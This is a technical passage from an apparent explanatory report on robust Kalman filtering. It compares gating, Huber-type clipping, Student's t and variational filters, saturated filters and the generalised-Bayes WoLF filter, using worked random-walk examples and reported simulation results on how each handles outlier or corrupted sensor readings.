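In the random walk, K is 0.5 and P is 1, so a corruption of c units has an influence of c²/8. A corruption of 2 units, about the size of an ordinary residual, has an influence of 0.5. At 20 units the influence is 50, and at 100 it is 1,250. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that the influence is unbounded for the standard filter and for the extended filter, which fixes its tangents for the update before it uses the reading. They also prove that a filter can bound the influence by giving less weight to surprising readings.

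Calvet, Czellar and Ronchetti (2015), in *Robust Filtering*, instead count a filter as robust if the relative error in the state's distribution is at most proportional to the size of the flaw in the model. Standard filters fail this test too, even in the simplest cases.

### Can the engineer simply raise R?

If the real noise has a larger variance than the filter assumes, an obvious reply is to give the filter the larger variance. Schick and Mitter describe this remedy. When a fraction ε of the readings are outliers, the engineer replaces the ordinary noise variance with an average:

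- R = (1 − ε) R_ordinary + ε R_outlier

Suppose each reading in the random walk has a 5% chance of being bad, independently of the others. Bad readings have a noise variance of 200 and the rest have the usual 2. The overall noise variance is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200 = 11.9.

For any fixed gain K and noise variance R, the long-run mean squared error V satisfies

- V = (1 − K)² (V + 1) + K² R

The filter tuned to clean noise keeps its gain of 0.5, which gives V = 4.3, although it still calculates an error variance of 1. The bad readings, one in twenty, account for more than three quarters of V. Tuning the filter to a noise variance of 11.9 lowers the gain to about 0.25 and V to 2.99, the lowest any linear filter can reach in the long run.

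| Method | Gain | Error with 5% bad readings | Error with clean readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 1 | 11.9 | 2 |
| Filter tuned to clean noise | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Filter tuned to overall variance | 0.25 | 2.99 | 1.57 |
| Filter told which readings are bad | Varies | About 1.07 | 1 |

Raising R improves the estimates on the contaminated data, but it increases the error by 57% when the sensor works properly. It also slows the response to real changes. After a jump of 4 units and three perfect readings, the estimate has moved only 2.3 units, compared with 3.5 at the original gain.

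Raising R still leaves a single outlier with unlimited influence. When the gain drops from 0.5 to 0.25, a reading that is off by 100 moves the estimate by 25 instead of 50, but each later reading removes only a quarter of the remaining error, so it takes twelve good readings instead of six to bring the error below 1. Summed over time, the displacement is 100 with either gain. Raising R spreads that total over more steps, which reduces a penalty on the squared error but not one proportional to the error.

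The last row of the table shows how much room there is for improvement. A filter that knows which readings are bad can skip them and rely on its prediction at those steps. It loses very little accuracy, because one skipped reading only briefly raises the variance from 1 to 2. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of oracle as the standard for judging robust filters, since a single corruption can give the ordinary filter an unbounded error.

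A real filter has to infer from the residuals which readings are bad, so it cannot quite match the oracle. However, the bad readings that are hardest to recognise also do the least damage. If the noise in the bad readings is Gaussian, about a third of them fall within 6 units of the prediction, and at a gain of 0.5 these move the estimate by at most 3 units.

### What survives without Gaussian noise

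The calculation of V used only the variances of the steps and the sensor noise. Similarly, the filter's optimality among linear estimators requires finite, known means and covariances but, as Uhlmann and Julier stress, no particular shape of distribution.

*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) notes that a nonlinear estimator may have a smaller error than a linear one when the noise is not Gaussian. Schick and Mitter name one exception, elliptical processes, for which a linear estimate is still optimal. An example is noise that is Gaussian within each run but whose scale varies randomly between runs. Occasional outliers within a run do not fit this description.

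Morris (1976), in *The Kalman filter*, calls the filter a robust estimator in his subtitle and proves that, for one class of problems with incompletely known statistics, it is minimax, meaning it has the smallest possible worst-case error. This is consistent with the results above. In the random walk, the filter tuned to a variance of 11.9 has an error of 2.99 whatever the shape of the noise. No filter does better if the noise is Gaussian, so an engineer who knows only the variance cannot guarantee an error below 2.99. A nonlinear filter can use information that the minimax result leaves out, such as the knowledge that 95% of the readings are good.

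Schick and Mitter instead attribute the conflict to the squared-error criterion, which a few huge errors dominate, and advise against seeking optimality by that criterion when the noise is heavy-tailed. But the criterion is only part of the problem, because a nonlinear filter can have a much lower mean squared error than a linear one.

In *State Estimation for Linear Systems with Non-Gaussian Measurement Noise via Dynamic Programming*, Yoosefian Nooshabadi and Lessard (2025) measured such differences on a simulated two-dimensional rotating system. They tried six non-Gaussian noise distributions with finite variance, matched to the same variance wherever possible. For comparison they used a particle filter, which represents the state's distribution with many random samples (here 1,000) and can work with any known noise distribution.

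The Kalman filter's root mean square error hardly varied, from 0.204 to 0.217, as one would expect if only the variance matters. The particle filter's advantage depended strongly on the shape of the noise. With mildly skewed noise, its error was 0.205, against 0.213 for the Kalman filter. With impulsive noise, in which 10% of the readings had a variance of 25 and the rest 0.56, its error was 0.173, against 0.212 for the Kalman filter. The particle filter took more than 60 times as long to run. A nonlinear rule can also make the error larger if it does not suit the noise. On noise with two peaks, one robust filter had an error of 0.318, against 0.217 for the Kalman filter.

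A Kalman filter's estimate is a weighted sum of many readings, and sums tend towards a bell curve, but the weights fall off too quickly to make the noise Gaussian. At a gain of 0.5, the estimate reduces noise only as much as an equal average of three readings would. Even large sums converge slowly in the tails. In *The Kalman-Lévy filter*, Sornette and Ide (2001) estimate that for sums with power-law tails and finite variance, the bell curve holds only out to about 2.1 standard deviations with 100 terms and 3.7 with a million. Beyond that point, large errors, which can make a vehicle crash, remain much more frequent than the curve predicts.

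### When the variance is infinite

Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom), have no finite variance. If the sensor noise has such a distribution, no value of R is correct. Any linear estimate that puts some weight on a reading then has an infinite mean squared error, so the best linear filter by that criterion would ignore the sensor. In the random walk, that filter's error variance would grow by 1 at every step.

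Sornette and Ide keep the linear form and change the criterion. They assume that the errors in the prediction and in the reading both have a density that falls off as C/|w|^(1+μ) for large errors w. A smaller exponent μ means heavier tails, and the variance is infinite when μ is 2 or less. The scale factor C sets how common large errors are. A weighted average of prediction and reading has the same exponent as its parts, so no choice of gain can make the tails thinner. The gain affects only the scale factor of the result, which Sornette and Ide minimise. For μ above 1 the best gain is

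- K = 1 / (1 + λ^(μ/(μ−1)))

where λ is the typical size of the reading's errors divided by that of the prediction's errors. At μ = 2 the formula matches the Kalman gain, with scale factors in place of variances. If the reading's errors are typically twice as large as the prediction's, the gain is 0.2 at μ = 2, 0.11 at μ = 1.5 and 0.015 at μ = 1.2. For μ below 1, averaging no longer helps at all, and the best linear rule is to keep whichever source has the smaller scale factor and discard the other. At any gain above zero, the influence of a single reading is still unlimited.

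Nonlinear filters do not need the noise to have a finite variance. Yoosefian Nooshabadi and Lessard could not run the standard Kalman filter on Cauchy noise, which has no finite variance, but their particle filter had an error of 0.216 on it, about the same as the Kalman filter's error on finite-variance noise. Their own nonlinear filter, which makes a new approximation of the noise distribution around each residual, had an error of 0.228 and took about as long to run as it did on finite-variance noise.

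## How do robust filters limit the effect of outliers?

A robust filter applies a smaller gain to a reading when the residual, the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction, is unusually large. The main designs differ in how they treat such a reading. A gate discards it, a Huber-type filter caps the correction, and a filter based on a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks the correction towards zero as the residual grows. All of them rely on the prediction, which can itself be wrong.

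### Gating

A gate first divides the residual by its expected spread. With several sensors, the scaled size is the Mahalanobis distance d:

- d² = vₜᵀ Sₜ⁻¹ vₜ

If d is at most a threshold c, the filter makes its usual update. Otherwise it sets the gain to zero and keeps the prediction and its covariance, as if no reading had arrived. The test adds almost no computation. The usual choice of c lets 99% of clean readings through (Shankar, Wilms and colleagues, 2025, *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation*). For one sensor, that makes c 2.58.

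In the settled random walk, S = P⁻ + R = 4, so the gate discards any reading more than 5.15 units from the prediction. After a reading of 100, the estimate stays at 0 and its variance rises from 1 to 2, an increase in uncertainty that the standard filter would not show.

A 99% gate should discard one clean reading in a hundred. Shankar and colleagues found that it discards more, because a rejection leaves the estimate out of date, which makes the next residual larger and another rejection more likely. They call this a cascade. In the worst case, known as lock-out, the filter keeps rejecting good readings because its estimate is wrong.

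Suppose the point in the random walk jumps from 0 to 20 and stays there, and the sensor reports its position without error. Every residual is now 20. Each rejection adds 1 to S, but the gate widens only with the square root of S, so the filter rejects 57 correct readings before it accepts one. A filter that uses precomputed steady-state covariances never widens its gate, so it would keep rejecting the correct readings indefinitely.

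Shankar and colleagues propose multiplying the covariance by a factor b after each rejection, and recommend b = 2. In the example, this cuts rejections from 57 to five. However, if six bad readings of 20 arrive in a row, the filter rejects the first five, accepts the sixth, moves its estimate to 19.6 and then rejects the next four good readings. Shankar and colleagues advise against a larger b because of this failure.

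The gate's width also depends on R, which engineers often estimate from data that contain outliers. If they overestimate R, the gate is too wide. In one of Shankar and colleagues' simulations, a distant cluster of false values replaced 10% of the readings. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimated the sensor noise with 83 times the error of an oracle that knew which readings were bad. Their own method, which alternates between flagging outliers and refitting the model until the two agree, came within 2% of the oracle.

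Small outliers pass through any gate. A reading of 5.1 still moves the random-walk estimate by 2.55, while one of 5.2 does not move it. With several sensors, a single test on d also discards the good readings along with the bad one. *NIR-EKF* (2026) models outliers in the individual components of the reading, and notes that with existing methods for this case, it is still difficult to balance the amount of computation against the risk of discarding valid data.

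### Huber-type filters

Peter Huber's loss function, from 1964, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

- φ(a) = a²/2 if |a| ≤ λ, and λ(|a| − λ/2) otherwise

Its slope, which sets the pull of a reading, grows with the error up to λ and then stays constant. Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012), in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*, apply the same idea directly to the correction:

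- mₜ = mₜ⁻ + H_b(Kₜ vₜ), where H_b(x) = x · min(1, b/|x|)

The filter applies the usual correction if its length is at most b, and otherwise shortens it to length b. The covariance equations stay the same because Ruckdeschel and colleagues found little benefit in changing them. Clipping therefore adds very little computation, but the reported variance does not show when a correction has been clipped.

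Ruckdeschel and colleagues give two ways to choose b. The engineer can fix an "insurance premium", the percentage by which the error may rise on clean data. A given premium can mean very different things in different systems, however. If ignoring the new reading altogether would raise the error by only 5%, no clipping height costs 10%. They prefer to choose the fraction r of bad readings that the filter should withstand, and find that r = 0.1 gives sensible results in most models. The clipping height then solves

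- (1 − r) E(|Kv| − b)₊ = r b

where the expectation is over clean data and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. In the random walk, Kv has a standard deviation of 1, and the equation gives b = 1.14. A reading of 100 now moves the estimate by 1.14 instead of 50. On clean data, clipping a single update raises its error variance by about 11%.

Ruckdeschel (2010) shows in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* that no rule has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than this one when arbitrary values replace up to a fraction r of the readings. The theorem assumes that the prediction error is Gaussian, which is no longer exactly true once the filter has clipped a correction. It also assumes that the false values are independent of the true state. A faulty sensor may meet this condition, but an attacker who can see the state can choose false values that depend on it.

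A Huber-type filter gives every reading some weight. Ten consecutive readings of 100 would move the random-walk estimate by 11.4 units, whereas the plain gate would discard all ten.

### Heavy-tailed noise models

Noise with a Student's t-distribution is Gaussian noise whose variance is random. The variance for each reading comes from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape ν/2 and scale νs²/2. Most of the variances are moderate, but a few are very large, which produces the heavy tails.

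If the filter knew the variance behind each reading, it could use it as R in an ordinary Kalman update. The only evidence about that variance is how far the reading lies from the true state, which is what the filter is trying to estimate. The usual solution is to alternate between the two:

1. Start with the prediction as the estimate m.
2. Compute e = y − m, the distance from the reading to the estimate.
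3. Set the noise variance to (νs² + e²)/(ν + 1).
4. Redo the Kalman update from the prediction with this variance, and return to step 2 until m stops changing.

In the random walk with ν = 4 and s² = 2, as in the earlier table, a reading of 20 gives a variance of 81.6 and an estimate of 0.48 in the first round. The second round gives 77.8 and 0.50, and further rounds change almost nothing. A borderline reading of 6 takes longer to settle. The estimate goes from 1.11 to 1.43 to 1.54 in the first three rounds and reaches 1.60 after about five.

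This procedure finds the most probable state. A variational filter instead approximates the joint distribution of state and variance as a product of two simpler distributions, one for the state and one for the variance. Each depends on averages over the other, so the filter still alternates between them, and step 2 uses e² plus the variance of the estimate. Yu and colleagues do the same for the asymmetric Laplace distribution and offer two versions. The exact version reprocesses the entire history for each new reading, so it slows down as it runs. The fast version treats the previous result as Gaussian and iterates only on the newest reading.

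*Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers* (2026) credits filters based on Student's t with solid theory and low computational cost.

These filters are most vulnerable to moderately large readings. In the random walk, a reading of 4.6 moves the t-based estimate furthest, by 1.8 units. Ruckdeschel similarly notes that extreme values hardly affect an older filter of this type, but that the readings that harm it most are much harder to notice in the data. An attacker can deliberately choose these less noticeable readings.

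### Outliers in the dynamics as well

The filters so far treat the prediction as trustworthy. Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, also allow for shocks to the system itself, such as a sudden push on a vehicle. Their estimate approximately minimises a sum of two Huber losses, one on the distance from the prediction and one on the distance from the reading. Starting from the prediction, m⁰ = mₜ⁻, each pass computes

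- mᵏ = mᵏ⁻¹ + K σ(y − H mᵏ⁻¹) + (I − KH) ρ(m⁰ − mᵏ⁻¹)

The function σ clips the distance from the estimate to the reading at λ_y standard deviations of the sensor noise. The function ρ clips the distance from the estimate back to the prediction at λ_x standard deviations of the prediction's error. In the first pass the ρ term is zero, so the filter only clips the residual. Each later pass applies another correction toward the reading but limits the correction back toward the prediction, which lets the estimate follow a shock.

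Yang and Boyd tested the filter on two simulated systems, a vehicle and a chain of three chemical reactors. For the vehicle, 10% of the readings had 100 times the usual noise variance and 10% of the random forces had ten times the usual variance. For the reactors, both kinds of outlier had 100 times the usual variance. The table gives root mean square errors over 1,000 time steps.

| Filter | Vehicle | Reactors |
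|---|---|---|
| Standard Kalman | 4.55 | 2.46 |
| Saturated, one pass | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| Saturated, two passes | 3.19 | 1.25 |
| Saturated, three passes | 3.15 | 1.21 |
| Huber losses minimised fully | 3.15 | 1.56 |

The second pass helps much more in the reactors, where the shocks are larger. When Yang and Boyd removed the outliers from the test data, the two-pass filter did worse than the standard one, with errors of 1.50 against 1.40 for the vehicle and 0.78 against 0.68 for the reactors. Each comparison uses a single test run. They also tuned the thresholds on data with the same mix of outliers as the test data, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real system.

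With precomputed gains, the number of operations in a pass grows with the square of the number of state variables, as it does for the steady-state Kalman filter. It grows with the cube for filters that recompute the covariance at every step. The full minimisation uses a general-purpose solver, which typically takes around 20 iterations.

This approach is limited when one sensor measures a one-dimensional state, because the engineer's choice of thresholds determines in advance whether a large disagreement is treated as a bad reading or a real shock. In the random walk, with Yang and Boyd's thresholds for the vehicle, λ_x = 0.1 and λ_y = 1.8, two passes move the estimate by 2.5 units for a reading of 20. Repeating the passes until the estimate converged would bring it to 19.9, because the reading has the higher threshold. Swapping the thresholds would leave it near 0.

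### Robustness against adaptivity

A large residual may also mean that the sensor has become noisier and will stay that way. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Robust Kalman Filters*, distinguish robust filters, which raise their noise estimate for one reading and then return to the old value, from adaptive filters, which keep the revised estimate for later readings.

In their filter, the noise variance for a single reading is

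- λ = τ² + e²/ν

which slightly simplifies the formula in step 3 above. Here τ² is the filter's standing belief about the noise and e²/ν is the temporary inflation. The robust version keeps τ² fixed. The adaptive version updates it after every reading:

- new τ² = ρ τ² + (1 − ρ)(e² + variance of the estimate)

The forgetting factor ρ sets how fast the filter adjusts. With ρ = 0.99, the filter takes about 100 steps to complete most of an adjustment. A lower ρ speeds this up but makes τ² fluctuate more when the noise is steady.

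The adaptive version is very sensitive to outliers. In the random walk, with ρ = 0.99, a single reading of 100 would raise the estimated noise variance from 2 to about 102, and the estimate would take about 390 further readings to fall back below 4. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that each reading is an outlier by comparing how well it fits ordinary noise with how well it fits noise of nine times the variance. The higher this probability, the less the reading changes τ².

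On a tracking problem where 5% of the readings had 100 times the usual variance, Li and colleagues' robust filter had a position error of 0.053, compared with 0.111 for the Kalman filter. A conventional variational filter was equally accurate but used four iterations per reading, while theirs used 1.1 on average.

The results were less clear-cut when the noise level also drifted. On a simulated motor and load with outliers in the readings, the full filter cut the error in the estimated disturbance from 0.36 to 0.20, but the conventional variational filter did just as well on that measure. With outliers in the dynamics instead, the full filter and the plain Kalman filter differed by less than 5% on four of the five quantities. Li and colleagues tested sudden changes in the noise level only on a filter without the outlier probability. A filter that includes it would probably adapt more slowly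 to a sudden rise in noise, because the rise would at first look like a run of outliers.

One robust filter has separate settings for each component of the prediction and each sensor, so an engineer can specify where outliers are likely. In a simulation of a four-legged robot crossing slippery ground, the doubtful assumption was that a planted foot stays put. With heavy-tailed noise only on the feet, the filter's position error was 2.5 centimetres, compared with 11.2 centimetres for a conventional filter.

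*A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (Liu, 2026) extends WoLF, the generalised-Bayes filter described in the next section. The extended filter gives less weight to surprising readings and also inflates the predicted covariance when residuals are large. In one simulated scenario with both kinds of noise, Liu reports smaller worst-case losses than for the standard filter and WoLF.

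The two adjustments work against each other, though. Down-weighting raises the effective noise variance roughly with the square of the residual, and inflation raises the prediction's variance at the same rate, so the gain levels off instead of falling to zero. With an illustrative smoothing parameter of 0.9 and weighting constant of 2, Liu's formulas give a gain of about 0.29 in the random walk for any large residual. A reading of 100 would then move the estimate by about 29 units, and an outlier's effect would again have no upper limit.

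### Bad reading or real change?

A bad reading and a real jump look the same at first, so a filter can handle both only "with a certain delay", as Ruckdeschel puts it. The aim is to ignore bad readings and to follow real changes as fast as possible.

Ruckdeschel also describes a filter for the opposite case, in which the sensor is reliable and the system makes sudden jumps. The filter clips the part of the residual that it attributes to sensor noise and passes on the rest. Ruckdeschel suggests the name "hysteric filter" because it follows every change in the readings.

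The next table compares the filters on the random walk, starting from a settled estimate of 0. The second column shows how far a single reading of 20 moves the estimate. The third shows how many readings the estimate takes to come within 1 unit of the true position after a real jump to 20, with a perfect sensor.

| Filter | Shift from one reading of 20 | Readings needed after a real jump |
|---|---|---|
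| Standard Kalman | 10 | 5 |
| Gate | 0 | 58 |
| Gate, variance doubled after each rejection | 0 | 6 |
| Huber-type, b = 1.14 | 1.1 | 17 |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Saturated, two passes, vehicle thresholds | 2.5 | 8 |
| Hysteric, b = 1.14 | 18.9 | 2 |

Every filter that resists the bad reading follows the jump more slowly than the standard filter. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020) make the same criticism of robust filters in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*. The doubling gate looks like the best compromise here, but it is the one filter that can start following bad readings when six matching ones arrive in a row.

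Fisch and colleagues argue that after a large residual, a filter should allow for both a bad reading and a real change in the state. The state is probably near either the prediction or the reading, and hardly ever in between, which a single bell curve cannot represent. Their filter runs a set of Kalman filters in parallel, each with a different assumption about which readings were bad and which changes were real. On a random walk with a sudden jump, it needed only 20 parallel filters to give the two explanations about equal weight at first, as intended, and then identify the correct one from the next reading.

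Some changes take much longer to detect. When Fisch and colleagues changed the trend of a series at step 800, their filter first detected the change around step 820, and its estimate of when the change had begun was still uncertain. Ruckdeschel and colleagues show that if the sensors do not measure every part of the state, some shocks are impossible for any filter to detect at the moment they happen. For example, a sudden change in velocity does not affect a position reading until the vehicle has moved.

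Ruckdeschel's compromise runs the Huber-type filter and the hysteric filter side by side. It normally reports the Huber-type estimate but switches to the hysteric filter's values after a run of large residuals, since a real change produces many of these and one bad reading should produce only one. A window of five readings worked well in the examples, though the method has trouble when a bad reading and a real change fall in the same window.

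These delays add to the reaction time of a policy that has to act quickly. At 50 readings a second, close to the rate in the drone-interception work, the standard filter needs 0.1 seconds to follow the jump in the table, the Huber-type filter 0.34 seconds and the plain gate almost 1.2 seconds. If the jump is an obstacle that has suddenly come closer, the policy keeps acting on the old distance for that long. The tests described here measured the error of the estimate without a learned policy in the loop, so they do not show how much such a delay would reduce control performance.

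The choice of filter should therefore depend on whether accepting a corrupted reading or rejecting a correct one would do more harm. A policy that regulates a slow process loses little by waiting a few steps, so it can use a strict filter. A collision-avoidance policy may do better with a filter that accepts the reading at once, even if the policy sometimes brakes unnecessarily. Averaging the estimates that result from accepting and rejecting the reading can be worse than using either one. If an obstacle is equally likely to be at 0 or at 20, an estimate of 10 may lead the policy to steer for a gap that does not exist.

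A second, independent sensor can often show immediately whether a jump is real, because a real jump appears in both sensors and a fault usually in only one. Without a second sensor, the filter can still provide a warning signal to the policy. A gate does this through its growing variance, but a Huber-type filter with unchanged covariance equations gives no such signal, so its designer would have to pass the residual to the policy as an extra input. The policy's training would also have to include both bad readings and real jumps.

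## How does generalised-Bayes filtering work, and what does it guarantee?

Generalised Bayes replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that the designer chooses. Duran-Martin and colleagues used it to derive the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), a Kalman filter that gives a reading less weight the further it lies from the prediction. Depending on the weighting function, WoLF acts like a gate or like a filter for heavy-tailed noise. It processes each reading in a single pass, and its developers proved that one corrupted reading can change its output by only a limited amount.

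### A loss in place of a likelihood

The likelihood in Bayes' rule has the form exp(−ℓ(x)), where ℓ(x) is the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is large when the state x explains the reading badly. For Gaussian noise of variance R, the penalty is (y − x)²/(2R) plus a constant. Generalised Bayes keeps the rule but lets the designer choose the penalty:

- new belief ∝ exp(−ℓ(x)) × prior

The symbol ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker set out a general framework for such updates in 2016.

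A designer who knows that some readings will be bad, but not how bad or how often, doesn't know the correct likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. Choosing a loss is easier because the designer only has to decide how much each error should count. But the result is no longer the probability of the state under a stated noise model, so a 95% interval may not contain the true position 95% of the time.

In 2020, Boustati and colleagues applied generalised Bayes to filtering with a particle filter, which needs many samples at each step. Duran-Martin and colleagues instead looked for a loss that would keep the Kalman filter's arithmetic.

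### Why a weight on the likelihood is a change in R

Their loss is the usual Gaussian penalty multiplied by a squared weight W². The filter computes W from the reading and the predicted reading. Leaving out terms that do not contain the state, the loss is

- ℓ(x) = ½ W² (y − Hx)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − Hx) = ½ (y − Hx)ᵀ (R/W²)⁻¹ (y − Hx)

The right-hand side is the ordinary penalty for a sensor with noise covariance R/W², so multiplying the log-likelihood by W² is the same as dividing R by W². A squared weight of 0.5 doubles the noise variance for that reading, and a squared weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 100. As the weight approaches zero, the filter ignores the reading.

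Because W does not depend on the unknown state x, the penalty stays quadratic in x. A Gaussian prior therefore still gives a Gaussian posterior, which the Kalman equations compute exactly. The penalty for Student's t noise is not quadratic, so filters based on it must iterate.

One step of WoLF runs as follows:

1. Predict mₜ⁻ and Pₜ⁻ as in the standard filter.
2. Compute the residual vₜ = yₜ − H mₜ⁻ and from it the squared weight w².
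3. Update the precision: Pₜ⁻¹ = (Pₜ⁻)⁻¹ + w² Hᵀ R⁻¹ H.
4. Compute the gain: Kₜ = w² Pₜ Hᵀ R⁻¹.
5. Update the estimate: mₜ = mₜ⁻ + Kₜ vₜ.

With w² = 1 this is the standard filter. The only extra computation is a single function of the residual, so the total still grows with the cube of the number of state variables. A variational filter needs that much computation in each iteration. However, WoLF's covariance depends on the readings, so an engineer can no longer compute the gains before switching the system on.

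Statisticians' earlier weighted likelihoods mostly gave every data point the same weight. In a Kalman filter, a constant weight would permanently raise R, but a single reading could still have unlimited influence. WoLF is robust because it calculates a new weight for each reading.

### Three weight functions

Duran-Martin and colleagues propose three functions, each with one constant c that sets its tolerance:

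- inverse multi-quadratic: W² = 1/(1 + |v|²/c²)
- Mahalanobis: W² = 1/(1 + vᵀR⁻¹v/c²)
- hard threshold: W² = 1 if vᵀR⁻¹v ≤ c, and 0 otherwise

The inverse multi-quadratic weight is 1 when the reading equals the prediction and falls smoothly as the residual grows, reaching one half when the residual is c. The constant c has the same units as the sensor, which is awkward when one sensor measures in metres and another in radians. The Mahalanobis version avoids this by scaling each residual by the sensor's noise.

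With the hard threshold, WoLF acts as a gate whose width depends only on R, so it does not widen when the prediction becomes uncertain. An ordinary gate does widen, because it divides the residual by its full expected spread, S, which includes the prediction's uncertainty. In the random walk, where P⁻ and R are both 2, a threshold of c = 13.3 rejects readings more than about 5.15 units from the prediction, as the 99% gate does. After a real jump to 20, WoLF with this threshold would reject correct readings for as long as the point stayed there, whereas the ordinary gate accepts one after 57 rejections. The smooth weights avoid this complete lock-out because they never reach zero.

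The filter applies a single weight to the whole reading, so one faulty sensor reduces the influence of all the others. For sensors with independent noise, Duran-Martin and colleagues therefore describe a variant that weights each component of the reading separately.

In 1981, West derived an update for Cauchy noise. For linear dynamics, its equation for the estimate is equivalent to WoLF's with the inverse multi-quadratic weight. Duran-Martin and colleagues also derive the Mahalanobis weight without generalised Bayes. They treat the variance behind each reading as random, as the Student's t model does, and take its most probable value while ignoring the uncertainty of the prediction. The smooth WoLF filter is thus close to a Student's t filter that stops after one round. Generalised Bayes allows a wider choice of weights. West's approach cannot produce the hard threshold, because it starts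 from a particular noise distribution.

### The random walk with c = 2

For the inverse multi-quadratic weight with c = 2, the squared weight is 4/(4 + r²), where r is the residual. The noise variance for that reading becomes 2(4 + r²)/4, or 2 + r²/2. With a predicted variance of 2, the gain and the correction are

- K = 2/(2 + 2 + r²/2) = 4/(8 + r²)
- correction = 4r/(8 + r²)

The table shows the results when the prediction is 0.

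| Reading | Noise variance used | Gain | Shift, WoLF | Shift, standard filter | Variance reported by WoLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 3 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 202 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 5,002 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 50 | 2.00 |

While the predicted variance is 2, no reading can move the estimate by more than 0.71. The correction reaches this maximum at a residual of √8, or about 2.8. As with the Student's t filter, the readings that shift the estimate most are only slightly unusual.

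WoLF's reported variance rises after an extreme reading, unlike the Huber-type filter's. After a reading of 100, it is 2 instead of the usual 1. All three weight functions stay between 0 and 1, so WoLF never reports less uncertainty than the standard update would from the same prediction.

A value of c = 2 is strict for this system because the typical residual is also 2, and WoLF halves the squared weight of a reading with that residual. On clean data, WoLF's error variance after one update from the settled state is 1.31, compared with 1 for the standard filter and about 1.11 for the Huber-type filter with b = 1.14.

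### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem uses the posterior influence function, which compares the filter's whole output, estimate and covariance, with and without the corruption. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, or the extended filter's linear approximation, Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that WoLF's influence function is bounded under two conditions:

- W stays below some finite limit for every possible reading y.
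- W² times the size of y also stays below a finite limit.

Both outputs are Gaussian, so the divergence between them consists of a part that compares their covariances and a part that depends on the distance between their means. The argument takes the two parts in turn:

1. The precision after the update is the predicted precision plus w² Hᵀ R⁻¹ H. It can never fall below the predicted precision, and the first condition stops it from growing without limit. The covariance therefore stays within fixed bounds whatever the reading, and so does the part of the divergence that depends on covariances.
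2. The estimate moves by w² P Hᵀ R⁻¹ v. The first step bounds P, while H and R are fixed. Only w² v could still grow, and the second condition prevents it.

All three weight functions meet the conditions. For the inverse multi-quadratic weight, W²|v| reaches its maximum of c/2 when the residual equals c. A squared weight that fell in proportion to 1/|v| would just meet the conditions, because the product would level off at a constant, but one that fell more slowly would not.

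Suppose the true reading in the random walk would have matched the prediction exactly. Replacing it with a reading of 100 has an influence of 1,250 on the standard filter and about 0.15 on WoLF with c = 2. The influence on WoLF peaks at about 0.3, for a false reading near 3.5. Duran-Martin and colleagues found similarly shaped influence curves when they corrupted the last of 20 readings in a simulated tracking problem. The peak for the hard threshold was higher than for the smooth weight and fell just inside the cut-off, where a false reading still counts in full.

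A version of the guarantee also holds for the ensemble Kalman filter. This filter outputs a set of sample states, for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not work, so the proof uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match the uncorrupted ones.

### What the bound leaves open

The limit on a single reading's influence can still be large. In the settled random walk, one reading can shift the estimate by at most 0.35c. With c = 200, WoLF still satisfies the theorem, but one reading could move the estimate by 71 units. The limit also depends on the prediction's uncertainty. With c = 2, it rises from 0.71 to 2.0 when the predicted variance rises from 2 to 10.

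The theorem bounds the effect of one corrupted reading, given all the earlier ones, but not the combined effect of many. If every reading in the random walk lies about 3.2 units ahead of the prediction, each one moves the estimate by 1 unit once the variance has settled, and this can continue indefinitely. An attacker could use such a sequence to lead the estimate anywhere, though more slowly than with the standard filter, whose estimate would move 1.6 units per step.

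The weight also measures a reading's distance from the prediction, not from the true value. If earlier readings have made the estimate wrong, a false reading that agrees with the estimate gets full weight and a correct one gets little.

### Tests on tracking, regression and a weather model

In the original paper's first test, the filters track an object moving in a plane at nearly constant velocity, using noisy readings of its position. Duran-Martin and colleagues simulated 500 trials of 1,000 steps for each of two kinds of bad data. In the first, the sensor noise followed a Student's t-distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, which has 201 times the variance the filters assumed. In the second, each reading had a 5% chance of being centred on twice the true position, an error that a software bug might cause.

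Experiments compared two versions of WoLF with the standard filter and two variational filters, one that estimates whether each reading is an outlier and one that estimates the noise covariance. Under Student's t noise, both versions of WoLF were more accurate than the variational filters, which did little better than the standard filter. With doubled position readings, only WoLF and the outlier-detecting filter followed the object.

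The table gives running times relative to the standard filter.

| Filter | Student's t noise | Doubled positions |
|---|---|---|
| WoLF, inverse multi-quadratic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| WoLF, hard threshold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variational, outlier detection | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Variational, noise covariance | 1.2 | 5.3 |

The variational filters' run times differ between the columns because their tuned number of iterations differs for each kind of noise. Boustati and colleagues' particle filter was about as accurate as WoLF but took much longer to run.

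The hard threshold did very badly in some trials with doubled positions. In one example it wrongly rejected about 7% of readings, and each rejection left the estimate out of date. The smooth weight had no such bad trials, which is a good reason to prefer it as a default.

The second test used the filter to train a neural network. The "state" was the network's weights (141 to 401 of them), and the "readings" were the target values in nine standard regression datasets, each with 308 to 45,730 examples. Duran-Martin and colleagues scaled the data so that genuine targets lay roughly between 0 and 1, then replaced 10% of the targets with random numbers between −50 and 50. They scored each method by the median error of its predictions because the corrupted targets would dominate the mean.

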